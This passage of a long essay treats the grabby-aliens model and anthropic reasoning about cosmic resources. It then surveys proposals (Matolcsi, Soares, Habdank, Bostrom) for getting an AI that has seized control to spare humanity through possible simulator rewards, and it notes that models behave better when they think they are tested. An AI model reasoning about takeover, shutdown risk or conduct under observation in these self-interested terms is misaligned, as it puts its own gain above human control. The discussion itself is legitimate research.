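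These differences affect whether it is wise to announce ourselves. A zoo keeper or a hidden ruler already knows we are here, so it would learn little from a radio message. A frightened civilisation might learn of us from the message but would probably not answer. A powerful signal could bring a destroyer that waits for signs of technology.

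## How much room other expanding civilisations would leave

Another civilisation could limit what we can achieve just by settling galaxies before our probes reach them, without hiding from us or attacking us. This limit is fixed because it depends on where and when other civilisations began and how fast they spread, none of which our behaviour would change. We do not know how strict the limit is, because that depends on how far away the nearest civilisation is, and astronomers have never seen one.

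Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate the distance anyway in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They consider "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a steady speed, visibly change the space they hold, keep others from arising there and die out only if another grabby civilisation displaces them. They start by asking why we exist so early.

### Hard steps and human earliness

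In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter suggested that life must pass through several very unlikely steps before it becomes intelligent. A step is "hard" if it would take much longer on average than a planet stays habitable. Suppose a planet is habitable for 5 billion years and a step takes 100 billion years on average. The chance of completing it in time is about 5%. If a second step is equally hard and can't begin until the first is over, the chance of completing both is half the square of 5%, or about 0.13%. If the planet stays habitable for twice as long, the chance of completing one step doubles and the chance of completing both quadruples. In general, the chance of completing n hard steps rises with the nth power of the time available.

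On the rare planets where every hard step happens, each step takes the same time on average, however difficult, and so does the period left over at the end. The length of any one of these periods can therefore be used to estimate n, the number of hard steps. Earth should support complex life for about another 1.1 billion years out of a total of 5.4 billion, which implies about four steps. But life seems to have appeared within about 400 million years, which implies 12 or 13. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle estimate and 3 to 12 as a plausible range. Cancer researchers use the same model for cells that need several rare mutations to become cancerous.

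About 95% of stars will outlive the Sun, some by a factor of roughly 2,000. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. If small, long-lived stars can have such planets, nearly all civilisations should appear in the very distant future, which makes it puzzling that ours has already appeared. The four researchers calculate that more than 99% of advanced life would appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than about 50 billion years.

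"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" proposes that humanity appeared early in the universe's history because civilisations have a deadline for arising in empty space. If grabby civilisations, which expand and stop others from arising in the space they take, will soon fill the universe, any civilisation that finds empty space around it must be an early one. This explanation works whatever kind of planet life needs. The usual alternative, that planets of small stars are uninhabitable, assumes that life elsewhere has to follow a path much like Earth's.

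### Fitting the model

In the model, grabby civilisations appear at random places. The chance that one has appeared in a given region by time t rises as (t/k)^n, unless another has already taken the region. Each civilisation then expands at speed s until it meets a neighbour. The only numbers to estimate are k, n and s.

The power n comes from the history of life on Earth, as above, and the timescale k comes from today's date. If our descendants ever become grabby, they will probably do so within about ten million years, a negligible time on this scale. The researchers therefore treat the present as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilisations begin. They argue that this is reasonable even if we never become grabby, just as someone on a strange planet could estimate its gravity from how high she thinks she could jump, without jumping.

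Hanson and colleagues infer the speed s from the fact that we see no grabby civilisations, and conclude that they spread at more than half the speed of light. On average, when a grabby civilisation begins, others already hold between a third and a half of the universe. If they spread slowly, we would probably see their territories, most of which would look much larger than the full Moon. If they spread at nearly the speed of light, we would have little warning. Ignoring the expansion of space, a civilisation that starts a billion light years away is visible for a billion years before it arrives if it spreads at half the speed of light, but for only about 110 million years if it spreads at 90%. A civilisation that fast has already taken most of the places from which somebody could see it.

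On these estimates, grabby civilisations now hold 40–50% of the universe, and each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. We would meet one roughly 200 million to 2 billion years from now. If there are six hard steps and civilisations spread at half the speed of light, half of them meet their first neighbour between 490 million and 2.2 billion years after they begin. With 12 hard steps and expansion at three-quarters of the speed of light, half do so between 190 and 880 million years after they begin.

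This is a severe limit compared with having the reachable universe to ourselves. By the model's count, Ord's sphere of 16.5 billion light years contains about 38 billion galaxies, so even 30 million would be less than 0.1% of them.

If we have neighbours, a million-year delay would also lose us more than Ord's figure of 0.02%. Suppose that neighbours travelling at our speed would meet us in every direction after 500 million years. If we set out a million years late, each border moves towards us by the distance they cover in half a million years, or 0.1% of its distance from us. We lose about 0.3% of our territory, fifteen times Ord's figure.

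### Why quiet civilisations would be rare too

Grabby civilisations presumably begin as quiet ones like ours. If a typical quiet civilisation has a 1 in R chance of becoming grabby, there are R quiet civilisations for each one that does. Multiplying the model's estimate of how common grabby civilisations are by R therefore gives how common quiet ones are.

With six hard steps, R has to be over 10,000 before we should expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy. To expect one that is active now, R has to be over ten million if quiet civilisations last a million years on average, or over 100 million if they last only 100,000 years. These figures assume expansion at the speed of light. At half that speed, the threshold for one ever having existed falls by a factor of 8, and the thresholds for one being active now fall by a factor of 4. The same R applies to us. If our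 galaxy has had many civilisations, our chance of ever expanding is probably below one in 10,000, perhaps because we will go extinct. People who think our chances are good should therefore expect to find nobody nearby.

This is awkward for the zoo hypothesis. A zoo kept by a thousand civilisations from our galaxy would require an R of more than ten million, because the required ratio rises in proportion to the number of civilisations. Practically all of them would have to be unable or unwilling to expand, which is the single-dissenter problem on a larger scale. A single keeper that never dies out would require a lower R, because it only needs to have arisen at some point, but R would still have to be over 10,000.

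However, the model cannot refute watchers, because its assumptions exclude them. Hanson and colleagues assume that anyone living inside a grabby civilisation's territory could see that they were, and that quiet civilisations never prevent others from becoming grabby. Vinding's silent rulers would break both assumptions. They expand without changing how the sky looks, and if they stop newcomers from expanding, R is high because of them. The sibling civilisation in Hanson's own account of hidden rulers breaks a third assumption, that civilisations originate independently. Two species descended from the same early microbes could easily both exist in a galaxy where life had begun only once. So the argument mainly counts against zoos that depend on many unrelated civilisations.

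### Doubts about the steps and the sky

In 2021 the four researchers knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that life on Earth passed through some hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) have since proposed that there may have been none, in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, published in *Science Advances* in 2025. On their account, Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for complex cells, animals and humans. Each became possible when the environment changed, and humans appeared fairly quickly once conditions allowed, so we are "on time", neither early nor late.

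If this is right, a longer-lived planet no longer has a millionfold advantage. The puzzle of why we appeared so early largely disappears, and so does the main reason for believing in a deadline. But we would not necessarily have more room, because without hard steps intelligent life may be more common, and more civilisations could be competing for the same space.

Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that three to nine hard steps still explain most of the relevant facts about Earth's history reasonably well. He says fewer steps would be enough if part of the time was spent waiting for the right environment. The two accounts can therefore be combined. The dispute is over whether any step was improbable once the environment allowed it, and one planet's history provides little evidence to settle that.

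The estimate of speed has a different weakness, since expanding civilisations may not be visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread between the stars without producing anything we would notice from far away. The best survey evidence excludes only very conspicuous civilisations. Astronomers who looked for waste heat from about 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight. They would have missed a civilisation using 1%. Hanson and colleagues accept that if expanding civilisations change their surroundings only subtly, the empty sky no longer shows that anyone expands quickly. They predict that the sky would then contain long circular arcs at the borders of territories, and astronomers could look for these.

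The model's makers also admit that it is crude. It assumes that every civilisation expands at the same speed, that none collapses, and that galaxies are spread evenly through space. The power law fits less well if we are among the first to appear, so the longest waiting times and largest territories are the least reliable results. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) starts from an even simpler model of spreading civilisations, on the grounds that a single doubtful assumption makes it easy to dismiss a whole idea. It suggests that something like this has reduced the grabby model's influence.

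S. Jay Olson's earlier models give a similar rough scale without using the hard-steps power law. The review *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) reports that they put expanding civilisations about a billion light years away.

### How the answer depends on observer selection

A more basic objection concerns what we may infer from our own existence. Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, rebuilds the model with eight uncertain quantities instead of three and applies SSA and SIA explicitly. It uses three starting views about how common life is. The table gives the resulting credence that we are alone in the observable universe, given that we see no grabby civilisations. SSA here treats us as randomly drawn from everyone in civilisations that have not become grabby.

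| Starting view of life elsewhere | Under SIA | Under SSA |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | below 0.1% | 64% |
| Middle | below 0.1% | 85% |
| Pessimistic | below 0.1% | 92% |

The SSA column contradicts Hanson and colleagues, who implicitly used SSA with the same group. Cook thinks they went wrong by changing groups halfway through. They compare us with civilisations on planets that last about as long as ours when they estimate the number of hard steps from the time Earth has left, but with civilisations on all planets, including those that last for trillions of years, when they say we are early.

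If we use the first group throughout, we are not especially early, because star formation is ending and every civilisation on a short-lived planet will appear within the next 50 billion years or so. If we use the second throughout, our position on a short-lived planet is evidence that there are few hard steps or that long-lived planets rarely support advanced life. Either would make us fairly typical even without a deadline.

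This objection seems good but doesn't settle the question, because the SSA result depends heavily on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. If we knew they could, we could no longer explain our position by assuming they don't, and SSA would also favour grabby civilisations. Astronomers may eventually find evidence on this, which is unusual for a question about outside powers.

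SIA leads to a firmer answer. Suppose civilisations are either so common that one would almost certainly have taken our galaxy by now, fairly common, or a million times rarer than in the second case. The empty sky rules out the first possibility. SIA then favours the second over the third by a million to one, because there would be a million times as many observers like us if it were true. We should therefore expect civilisations to be about as common as they can be without our having met one.

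In 2019, Lukas Finnveden estimated how much of the reachable universe other civilisations would leave for us. He started with very wide uncertainty about how often life arises, took into account that nobody has reached the Milky Way, weighted each possibility by the number of civilisations like ours, and simulated expansion at 80% of the speed of light. On average, probes from Earth find 95% of the reachable universe already occupied. If we had stayed at home, other civilisations would eventually have taken about 64% of the 5% that our probes reach first, and the other 36% would have remained empty. He also gives these figures as roughly 70% and 30%. Under different assumptions about planets, travel and the time life needs, the share that others would have taken ranged from about 50% to 80%. His method does not use the hard-steps power law, so the criticism by Mills and colleagues barely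 affects it.

Someone who rejects SIA but counts the choices of all her copies as her own makes the same decisions as someone who accepts it, if she wants to maximise total value. Cook finds that if she cares about average welfare instead, she should usually act as if we are alone.

The room left for us differs greatly between two of his example worlds. In one that fits our observations especially well, about 7,000 grabby civilisations arise in each volume the size of the observable universe, and ours would get around 0.1% of the space that light from Earth could reach. In the other, only about 150 arise and ours would get 31% of that space. He chose the second world because a person who wants to maximise total value has most reason to act as if she lives there. She can do more good in that kind of world, so it matters more to her than its probability suggests.

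Someone undecided between SSA and SIA should expect a share well above 5%. If she gives them equal weight, she should expect at least 45% of the reachable universe on average, because Finnveden's estimate gives a 5% share and Cook's middle estimate gives at least an 85% chance of getting all of it. Even if the share were certain to be only 5%, the case for caring about the far future would be hardly any weaker.

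### What our expansion would add

Other civilisations may still affect what we should do for the sake of the far future. If they would otherwise eventually use the space we take, our gain is partly offset by their loss. Suppose our civilisation could take 100 units of space, each worth 1 when we use it, and that others would otherwise take 70 of them. If each unit is worth v when they use it, our expansion adds a net value of 100 − 70v.

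| Value of their use | What they would have produced | What our expansion adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (v = 0) | 0 | 100 |
| Half as much as ours (v = 0.5) | 35 | 65 |
| The same as ours (v = 1) | 70 | 30 |

If other civilisations' use of the space is more than about 1.43 times as valuable as ours, the universe is better off without our expansion. If their use is as bad as ours is good, our expansion adds 170, because it also prevents harm. The calculation assumes that whoever arrives first keeps the space, and it leaves out wars and bargains between civilisations.

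The result affects the choice between helping humanity survive and improving what it does if it survives. Raising our chance of survival by one percentage point adds 1 unit of value if other civilisations' use of the space is worthless, but only 0.3 if it is as good as ours. Making our own use of the space 1% better adds about 1 unit in both cases, assuming we are very likely to survive. So the more valuable other civilisations are, the stronger the case for improving our future over securing it.

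In *Other Civilizations Would Claim 84% of Our Cosmic Resources*, part of a 2025 series, Maxime Riché estimates that if we never expanded, other civilisations would take 84% of the resources we would have claimed. If they used these resources as well as we would, our expansion would add only 16% of the value it would add if nobody else took them. Riché concludes that people concerned with the far future should give less priority to preventing extinction and more to AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI act on the values its makers intend. An AI that destroyed humanity might well settle the stars, so preventing that destruction is partly about who uses the space and how.

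His conclusion requires other civilisations to be about as valuable as ours, and he argues that we have no reason to think we are special. That would be a sensible starting point if we knew nothing about either side, but we know something about human values, and we can influence our descendants but not distant aliens. If the best futures are far better than ordinary ones, even a modest ability to steer ours could make it worth much more than a typical alien one.

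The share others would take is just as uncertain. Cook's middle estimate under SSA is an 85% chance that nobody else would use the space, so others would take at most 15 of the 100 units on average. Our expansion would then add at least 85 units on average, even if every alien civilisation were as good as our own.

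## How possible simulation changes bargaining between humans and an AI

An AI that had taken over the world would have no opponents left on Earth. It might still leave humans alone if it suspected that its world was a simulation and that the simulators would reward it for doing so. The simulators could be people in a world where AI never escaped human control, who simulate worlds where it did to see how the AI behaves.

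An AI might restrain itself because it thinks it may be in a simulation whose makers reward restraint. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces this idea to a proposal that Rolf Nelson posted on a message board in 2007. Bostrom mentions it in *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture".

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) suggests that an AI that believed it was simulated would cooperate with its supposed simulators for fear of being switched off. But the belief might not restrain the AI for long if it could gain vastly more in base reality than in a simulation. It might then decide to act as if the simulation hypothesis were false, as Vassar recommends to humans in his remark about Napoleon. Fear of shutdown would have more effect on an AI that would gain little from owning a universe because it could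 almost completely achieve its goal without one.

### An offer from a luckier world

Matolcsi turns the idea into a specific offer. He supposes that people in some worlds build a superintelligence that shares their values and then settle much of the reachable universe. They use a small part of that territory as follows.

1. They run many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are good enough that a young AI, just able to take over its world, cannot tell that it is in one.
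2. When an AI with other values takes over a simulated world, the simulators watch what it does.
3. To earn the reward, the AI must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave humans unharmed. It must then alter itself so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
4. It must make this alteration before it becomes much more intelligent or starts investigating whether it is simulated.
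5. If it does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, to use as it likes short of torturing anyone. If it does not, they stop it, and the best it can hope for is a computer to go on running on.

An AI that takes over in base reality never receives anything for sparing humans. It spares them because, when it has to choose, it cannot rule out being one of the simulated AIs. It can then settle the rest of the universe. As its territory grows, it may become confident that nobody would simulate so large a world, but by then it has already made itself unable to harm the people on Earth.

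Matolcsi regards this as a form of acausal trade, an exchange between parties who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of the other. Humans who kept control of their AI give planets to simulated AIs, and in return real AIs elsewhere spare humans who lost control. The spared humans would keep one planet out of some 20 billion galaxies. Matolcsi says this is still a huge tragedy for anyone who thinks more resources allow proportionally more value.

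An AI may be able to tell a test from reality, and if it knew it was in base reality, it would have no reason to accept the offer.

### How confident the AI has to be

Matolcsi's main example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, so ten planets are worth exactly ten times as much to it as one. Let p be its credence that it is in a simulation run by people who will pay it R planets for sparing humans. Suppose that in every other case, sparing them costs it one planet, Earth. It does better by sparing them if

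p × R > (1 − p) × 1, or p > 1/(R + 1).

With R = 10, the break-even credence is 1/11, or about 9%. An AI that is 20% confident of being in such a simulation expects to gain 2 planets and lose 0.8, so it should spare humans. One that is 5% confident expects to gain 0.5 and lose 0.95, so it should not spare them.

Matolcsi would vary the payment with how well the AI treats people, and the break-even credence depends on the payment. The table assumes that the AI gives up one planet in each case.

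| What the AI does | Payment | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves some humans alive, permanently and in freedom | 2 planets | 1/3 |
| Leaves humans alone on Earth | 10 planets | 1/11 |
| Also improves Earth in ways the simulators approve of and its people accept | 20 planets | 1/21 |

The AI could estimate p by counting, much as Bostrom's simulation argument does. Suppose that a fraction a of civilisations like ours keep control of their AI, that each of these simulates n AI takeovers, and that nobody else runs such simulations. Then

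p = (a × n) / (a × n + 1 − a).

Even if only 1% of civilisations keep control, a thousand simulations each would make p about 91%. Putting this expression into the break-even condition gives

a × n × R > 1 − a.

Each successful civilisation therefore has to give away a total, n × R, of more than (1 − a)/a planets. If a is 1%, that threshold is 99 planets, a tiny fraction of what a civilisation with billions of galaxies has.

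An AI surrounded by hopelessly disorganised humans might conclude that a is close to zero. Matolcsi would therefore simulate some civilisations less prepared than his own, so that an AI in a badly run world could not assume that humans everywhere had done as badly.

The reward would do much less to restrain an AI that was still fighting for control. Matolcsi would reduce the payment in proportion to the number of people the AI killed, but the AI could never lose more than ten planets this way. If killing billions of people raised its chance of winning 20 billion galaxies by one in a billion, that would be worth 20 galaxies to it. He accepts that the scheme would not stop an AI from using weapons of mass destruction if they helped it to win. The offer is mainly a reason to spare whoever is still alive after the fight.

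It also assumes that the AI acts on the calculation. Matolcsi points out that some people who are very shrewd in politics would never give up anything tangible because of an argument about simulators, and an AI might be like them.

### An AI that is easily satisfied

An AI with a modest goal should need less persuading. Suppose it cares only about surviving, and that sparing humans would raise its risk of destruction in base reality by one in a million. If the AI is in a simulation, Matolcsi would give it a 50% chance of survival if it spared humans and at most 25% if it did not. If p is the AI's credence that it is in a simulation, sparing humans raises its chance of survival by 0.25 × p and lowers it by 0.000001 × (1 − p). The two are equal when p is about four in a million, and above that the AI does better by sparing humans.

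Matolcsi thinks humans could ask this AI for much more than Earth. He would guarantee its survival if it built a successor that shared human values, made sure the successor would protect it, and handed over power. In a simulation, this deal would raise the AI's chance of survival from 50% to 100%. If the handover added a 1% risk of destruction in base reality, the AI would break even at a credence of 0.01/0.51, or about 2%, that it was in a simulation. If it accepted, humans would get back almost the whole universe.

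But an AI that gives up so much for such a small chance would do the same for anyone else who simulated it. Several commenters on Matolcsi's post made this point, and he agreed that the more ambitious bargain would probably fail because other simulators would make competing offers. He had also noticed that the AI could take the universe for itself, simulate its own early life many times and let every copy survive. He did not know whether it would prefer this to a handover.

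Competing offers are less of a problem when the humans ask only for Earth. One commenter suggested that a victorious AI could run its own simulations to cancel out the humans'. Matolcsi replied that rewarding the AIs takes more resources than simulating them. Some humans would give ten planets to save Earth, while an AI that values all planets equally would never give more than one planet to gain another. He therefore expects few others to outbid humans for Earth.

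### What the successful humans could afford

Matolcsi was replying to Nate Soares, who argued in a 2022 post, "Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things", that clever reasoning about simulations will not save us from an AI that does not share our values. Matolcsi reports that part of Soares's case is that nobody can buy something from such an AI for less than it is worth to the AI. Suppose humans ask for half the universe and promise to spend a fifth of that half on rewarding simulated copies of the AI. The AI would end up with at most 60% of the universe, when it could have kept all of it.

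Matolcsi agrees, which is why he asks for only one planet and offers ten in return, and why the ten would come from worlds where humans never lost control. He also agrees that we could not fool a superintelligence with simulations built using present technology, but says we can infer little from this about what a civilisation spanning many galaxies could do.

In the comments, Soares applied the same reasoning to the number of simulations. Suppose humans keep control in only one world in a billion, but simulate the AI a trillion times there. The AI should then put the odds that it is simulated at about 1,000 to 1. If they want it to give up a whole universe, it should still refuse, because the successful humans own only a billionth of everything and cannot offer more than that. When another commenter pointed out that Matolcsi was asking for one planet, Soares conceded that the deal could then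 be worth accepting for the AI. By the formula above, each successful civilisation would have to give up about a billion planets in total, still a tiny share of its territory.

Soares was right that the number of simulations does not matter on its own. The condition depends on the number of simulations times the reward in each (n × R), so an AI that maximises expected value should find a million simulations that offer ten planets each no more persuasive than one that offers ten million. Matolcsi accepts this but would still run the million simulations. He is not sure that the first AI to take over will maximise expected value perfectly, and it might ignore a tiny chance of an enormous reward while taking a probable small one seriously.

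Soares also suspects that the humans who could compensate the AI are far rarer than one in a billion. His argument uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, and improbable outcomes happen in branches with less weight. Someone who is 20% confident that we will keep control of AI should not infer that we do so in 20% of the branches. An engineer might give a bridge a 50% chance of holding a lorry, but the bridge probably holds in nearly every branch or in almost none. Perhaps alignment is likewise either easy enough for us to solve or much too hard.

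If a doomed civilisation could have been saved only by 75 coincidences, each with a 50% chance, the branches where it survived would have a relative weight of 2^-75, or about one in 4 × 10^22. To get one star from an AI that values all matter equally, the survivors would have to give about 4 × 10^22 stars in return. The reachable universe has only around 10^20, according to the star count behind Bostrom's estimate. Soares later explained that he chose 75 to mark the point where the survivors would have too few stars to trade for even one, not to estimate our chances.

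Matolcsi replies that he doubts the outcome is so nearly settled. He also sees no reason why the civilisations that carry out his proposal must have shared our history until recently. One that diverged from ours 200 years ago would do, as long as it was similar enough that his writing the proposal here is evidence that somebody there would carry it out.

His best reply is that Soares's own career makes little sense if the chance is near 2^-75. Quantum events influence who is born and who falls ill. If one researcher's career reduces the risk from AI by even one in ten billion, then a single coincidence that affects whether that researcher exists can change the outcome in far more than 2^-75 of the branches. Soares agreed that 75 coincidences would very probably be enough if they could start 50 years ago, but his best guess was that they would not be enough if they started today. He added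 that distant branches have many more doomed civilisations to rescue, and less reason to choose ours.

After a private discussion with Matolcsi, Soares withdrew one of his arguments, that simulators could not focus on civilisations that exist rather than merely possible ones. Simulators could wait until a species in their own territory was about to release a dangerous AI and make their offer there. He still thinks the scheme amounts to hoping that aliens will buy us from the AI. Their reasons might be strange, so he expects the future to be strange rather than pleasant.

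The number of simulators offering a reward matters more if the AI must give up more than one planet to spare humans. The quickest way to build probes might be to turn all of Earth into a factory, so leaving people there could delay the launch. Matolcsi cites Ord's estimate that a year's delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, and allows for up to one part in 100 million if other civilisations are expanding towards us. A reward of one part in ten million would again be ten times this larger loss, so the break-even credence would again be 1/11.

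But the successful humans can't offer more than everything they have. If the AI loses one part in 100 million by waiting a year, and humans keep control in fewer than about one world in 100 million, even that offer can't compensate the AI for the delay. Matolcsi accepts that the trade becomes difficult if humans keep control in only one world in a billion. His proposal therefore works even when the probability of success is quite low, but not when it is arbitrarily low.

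### Whether they would pay

The successful humans might also prefer to use their planets for something else. Soares suspects that one large flourishing universe is more than twice as good as two half its size. If so, giving up planets in one world to save a planet in another is a poor use of them. Matolcsi agrees that the trade is bad for a total utilitarian, someone who wants to maximise the sum of welfare everywhere, because the humans give away ten planets for each one they save.

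He answers that most people are not total utilitarians. They don't want AI to kill their friends and their friends' children, and many would give up a few distant planets to prevent it. A small minority could supply the resources for the scheme without anyone else's agreement. If everyone alive today received an equal share of the universe, 80 people would together own one part in 100 million of it.

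It is less clear that they would still want to keep their promise once they were safe. In the comments, one critic compared it to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures when he grows up. Matolcsi thought a rich adult would probably keep such a vow if it covered only one part in 100 million of his money. The critic replied that a small fraction would matter much more to future utilitarians, who would have a good use for every planet.

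An AI that doubted the promise would want better terms. If it thinks only half of those who run such simulations will pay, it needs a credence of 2/11, or about 18%, that it is in one of them to accept the deal. The simulators could bring this threshold back down to 1/11 by raising the payment to 21 planets.

Other commenters warned against firm promises because someone who commits to trading with unseen parties may be open to blackmail. Matolcsi then weakened his pledge. He said that if humans succeed and he lives to see it, he will remember how frightening the uncertainty was, and will argue for the scheme and contribute to it unless a serious new objection turns up.

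He also said that if he rewrote the post, he would put more emphasis on the scheme as insurance, though he still thought most people would do better to think about it in terms of simulations. Young civilisations do not yet know whether they will keep control of their AI, so each has a reason to favour a policy under which those that succeed rescue those that fail. The resources that the successful ones give up serve as the insurance premium. But a civilisation that already knows it has succeeded gains nothing further for itself by giving them up. As one commenter pointed out, such trades also only multiply whatever success humans have in controlling AI, so if no civilisation ever succeeded, none could rescue the others.

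Soares also asked how the successful humans would know what to offer, since one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. In Matolcsi's scheme, they can find out by studying the simulated AI, then give it whatever it wants. The simulated AIs would also want roughly the same range of things as the real ones. If one in a thousand AIs that take over wants obelisks, about one in a thousand of the simulated AIs will want them too, so a real obelisk-builder faces the same odds as a real paperclip-maker.

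Some AIs would have goals too horrible for humans to help fulfil, even as part of a bargain. Matolcsi would then look for a substitute. An AI that loved fox-hunting might get 30 planets instead of ten if it hunted only robot foxes that feel nothing. He accepts that no compromise would be possible with some AIs, and that they might destroy Earth because they expected nothing from the simulators.

If the successful humans simulate a takeover, it could be terrible for any conscious people living through it. Matolcsi would prefer the simulated humans to be imitations that feel nothing or parts played by willing actors from outside. If neither is possible, he would give them an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had existed. An actor couldn't play the AI, because the AI has to make a real choice. Matolcsi can't rule out that the AI is conscious, so he thinks its makers would owe it a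 decent existence even if it refused to cooperate.

### Offers and threats

A shop that gives regular customers a discount is making an offer, while a gang that says it will burn down a shop unless the owner pays is making a threat. The gang gains nothing from the fire itself and would start it only to influence shopkeepers, and the owner would be better off if the gang did not exist. More gangs will soon threaten a shopkeeper who is known for paying, so being someone who never pays is an advantage.

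Soares expects a capable AI to ignore threats for this reason. His 2022 post criticised schemes that would threaten simulated AIs with eternal torment. Matolcsi also rejects such schemes, mainly because he thinks they are wrong, and says his own proposal is an offer. An AI that spares humans gets ten planets, and one that doesn't can still keep running on a computer. He argues that, for most goals, the AI should be glad that somebody created simulated copies of it.

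Whether this is true depends on what the AI cares about. The paperclip-maker loses nothing if people in another world simulate it, and it may gain ten planets. Soares thought an AI that cared about the experiences of all its copies would see the scheme as a threat. This could happen under the terms for an AI that only wants to survive. Suppose one copy in base reality is sure to survive, and simulators create nine more. If all ten refuse to spare humans, each simulated copy has at most a 25% chance of surviving.

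| | Without simulations | With nine simulated copies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of surviving copies | 1 | 3.25 |
| Average chance of survival per copy | 100% | 32.5% |

The simulations benefit an AI that wants as many surviving copies as possible, even if it refuses to cooperate, but they harm one that wants each copy to have a good chance of survival, and that AI could reasonably treat them as a threat. Matolcsi could solve this by letting every copy survive whatever it did, but an AI that cared only about survival would then have no reason to cooperate. Promising a paperclip-maker ten planets is therefore much easier to defend as an offer than promising an AI a coin toss for survival.

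One commenter also objected that fooling a young superintelligence might provoke retaliation from older ones. Matolcsi replied that he was not trying to trick any AI into acting against its own interests, since the simulated AIs that cooperate do get their planets. He describes the scheme as people in luckier worlds giving up planets to rescue people in unluckier ones, and says it contains no clever trick, despite the title of his post.

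### Rewarding kindness to anyone weaker

Matolcsi's offer is no longer persuasive if an AI can prove that humans never had a realistic chance of controlling it. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) tries to address this problem by describing simulators powerful enough to edit what a world's inhabitants believe about mathematics and logic. For example, they could make a group of wizards believe that magic is mathematically certain to exist and that nobody could ever challenge their power. The simulators would then watch how the wizards treated weaker beings, and later give more resources to those who had been kind.

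If such tests are possible, an AI that has apparently proved that humans always lose cannot completely rule out that the proof is part of a test. The post suggests that, because of this remote possibility, the AI might devote one part in a billion of the universe to kindness towards weaker beings. That would be about 20 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, far more than the single planet Matolcsi asks for.

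In the discussion that followed, Matolcsi doubted that the AI could work out what such simulators wanted. It might wonder whether to protect humans, octopuses or rocks, and whether to look after existing beings or create new ones. It could not rely on its usual ways of choosing between these possibilities in a world where even logic might be false. He would begin with deals between the winners in branches that separated from ours during the race to build AI, and extend them only gradually to stranger beings. He agreed that trades across different systems of logic might eventually be worth trying, but saw "a decent chance that it basically won't work at all".

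*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* no longer requires humans to have had a real chance of success, but it loses nearly all the evidence about who the simulators are. In Matolcsi's scheme, the AI can at least study humans to guess what their descendants would reward. Simulators with completely unknown values might equally reward the opposite behaviour.

### Simulations run for other reasons

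An AI might also suspect that it is being simulated by people with no interest in saving humans. Tom Davidson (2026), in *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, argues that such simulators might still have a use for information about the AI's behaviour. Our period comes just before civilisation can make permanent deals, so simulating this period would show who ends up with power, what they value and whether they are willing to trade. Someone who ran the simulation for entertainment could sell this information to neighbours who wanted to trade with distant civilisations.

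His readers raised several doubts. We have no decision theory reliable enough to make us sure that acausal trade works. People often produce information that would be useful to others and never sell it. Entertainers might rerun an event ten times and keep the most exciting result, so their simulations would be a poor guide to what real civilisations do. And nobody can simulate every civilisation, so some might accept the benefits of trade without giving anything in return.

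One reply to the last point was that if each civilisation simulates a million others, each is also simulated a million times on average. Civilisations could then reward only those they had seen rewarding others. It is unclear whether they could reach such an arrangement.

If Davidson is right, an AI has more reason to think that a possible simulator cares how it behaves. But p includes only simulators who will reward the AI for sparing humans. Traders might want to know only whether the AI keeps its bargains, so Davidson's being right doesn't necessarily bring p closer to Matolcsi's 1/11.

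### A worldview made for AI

Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes that an AI believe from the start that a simulator is watching it. He observes that advanced AI models behave better when they think someone is testing them, so he constructs a worldview, which he calls Simulation Theology, in which someone always is.

In this worldview, an "optimizer" runs our world because humanity produces valuable data. If humanity died out or stopped producing such data, the simulation would be worthless, and the optimizer might end it, along with the AI. The optimizer may tolerate some harm to humans, but the AI cannot know how much, so it must not harm humans, coerce them or make them all alike. The optimizer also sees everything, so the AI gains nothing from deception.

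The optimizer would end a worthless simulation because it had no more use for it, whether or not doing so influenced any other AI. This makes the shutdown different from an offer or a threat, so the AI would have a reason to keep humanity productive even if it always ignored threats.

Habdank presents this as a hypothesis to test and reports no evidence that it works. He proposes experiments to test whether an AI behaves better when it is given a purpose, a stake in humanity's survival and a constant observer than when it is given only one of them. Even if the combination worked better, the effect might not last in a more capable AI. An AI that learned that people had invented the worldview to control it would have good reason to stop believing it. If it learned of Matolcsi's proposal, by contrast, it would have slightly more reason to believe that someone might really reward it. Matolcsi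 says this was his main reason for publishing the proposal.

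## The argument for deferring to a cosmic host

An AI that spares humans because a simulator might pay it is acting out of self-interest. In his 2024 draft on the cosmic host, the dominant power or powers in the cosmos, Bostrom argues that we may also have moral reasons to respect what outside powers want. His argument has five premises:

1. A cosmic host probably exists.
2. It may care about what happens in regions it does not control.
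3. It may be able to influence those regions indirectly.
4. It may support norms that apply across the whole cosmos.
5. We would have both prudential and moral reasons to respect such norms.

Bostrom concludes that any superintelligence we build should become a "good cosmic citizen" that respects the host's norms and cooperates with its members. Only the first premise of his argument is a claim that something is probable. The draft is a set of notes marked version 0.5, and his home page lists it without naming a journal.

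### Several routes to a host

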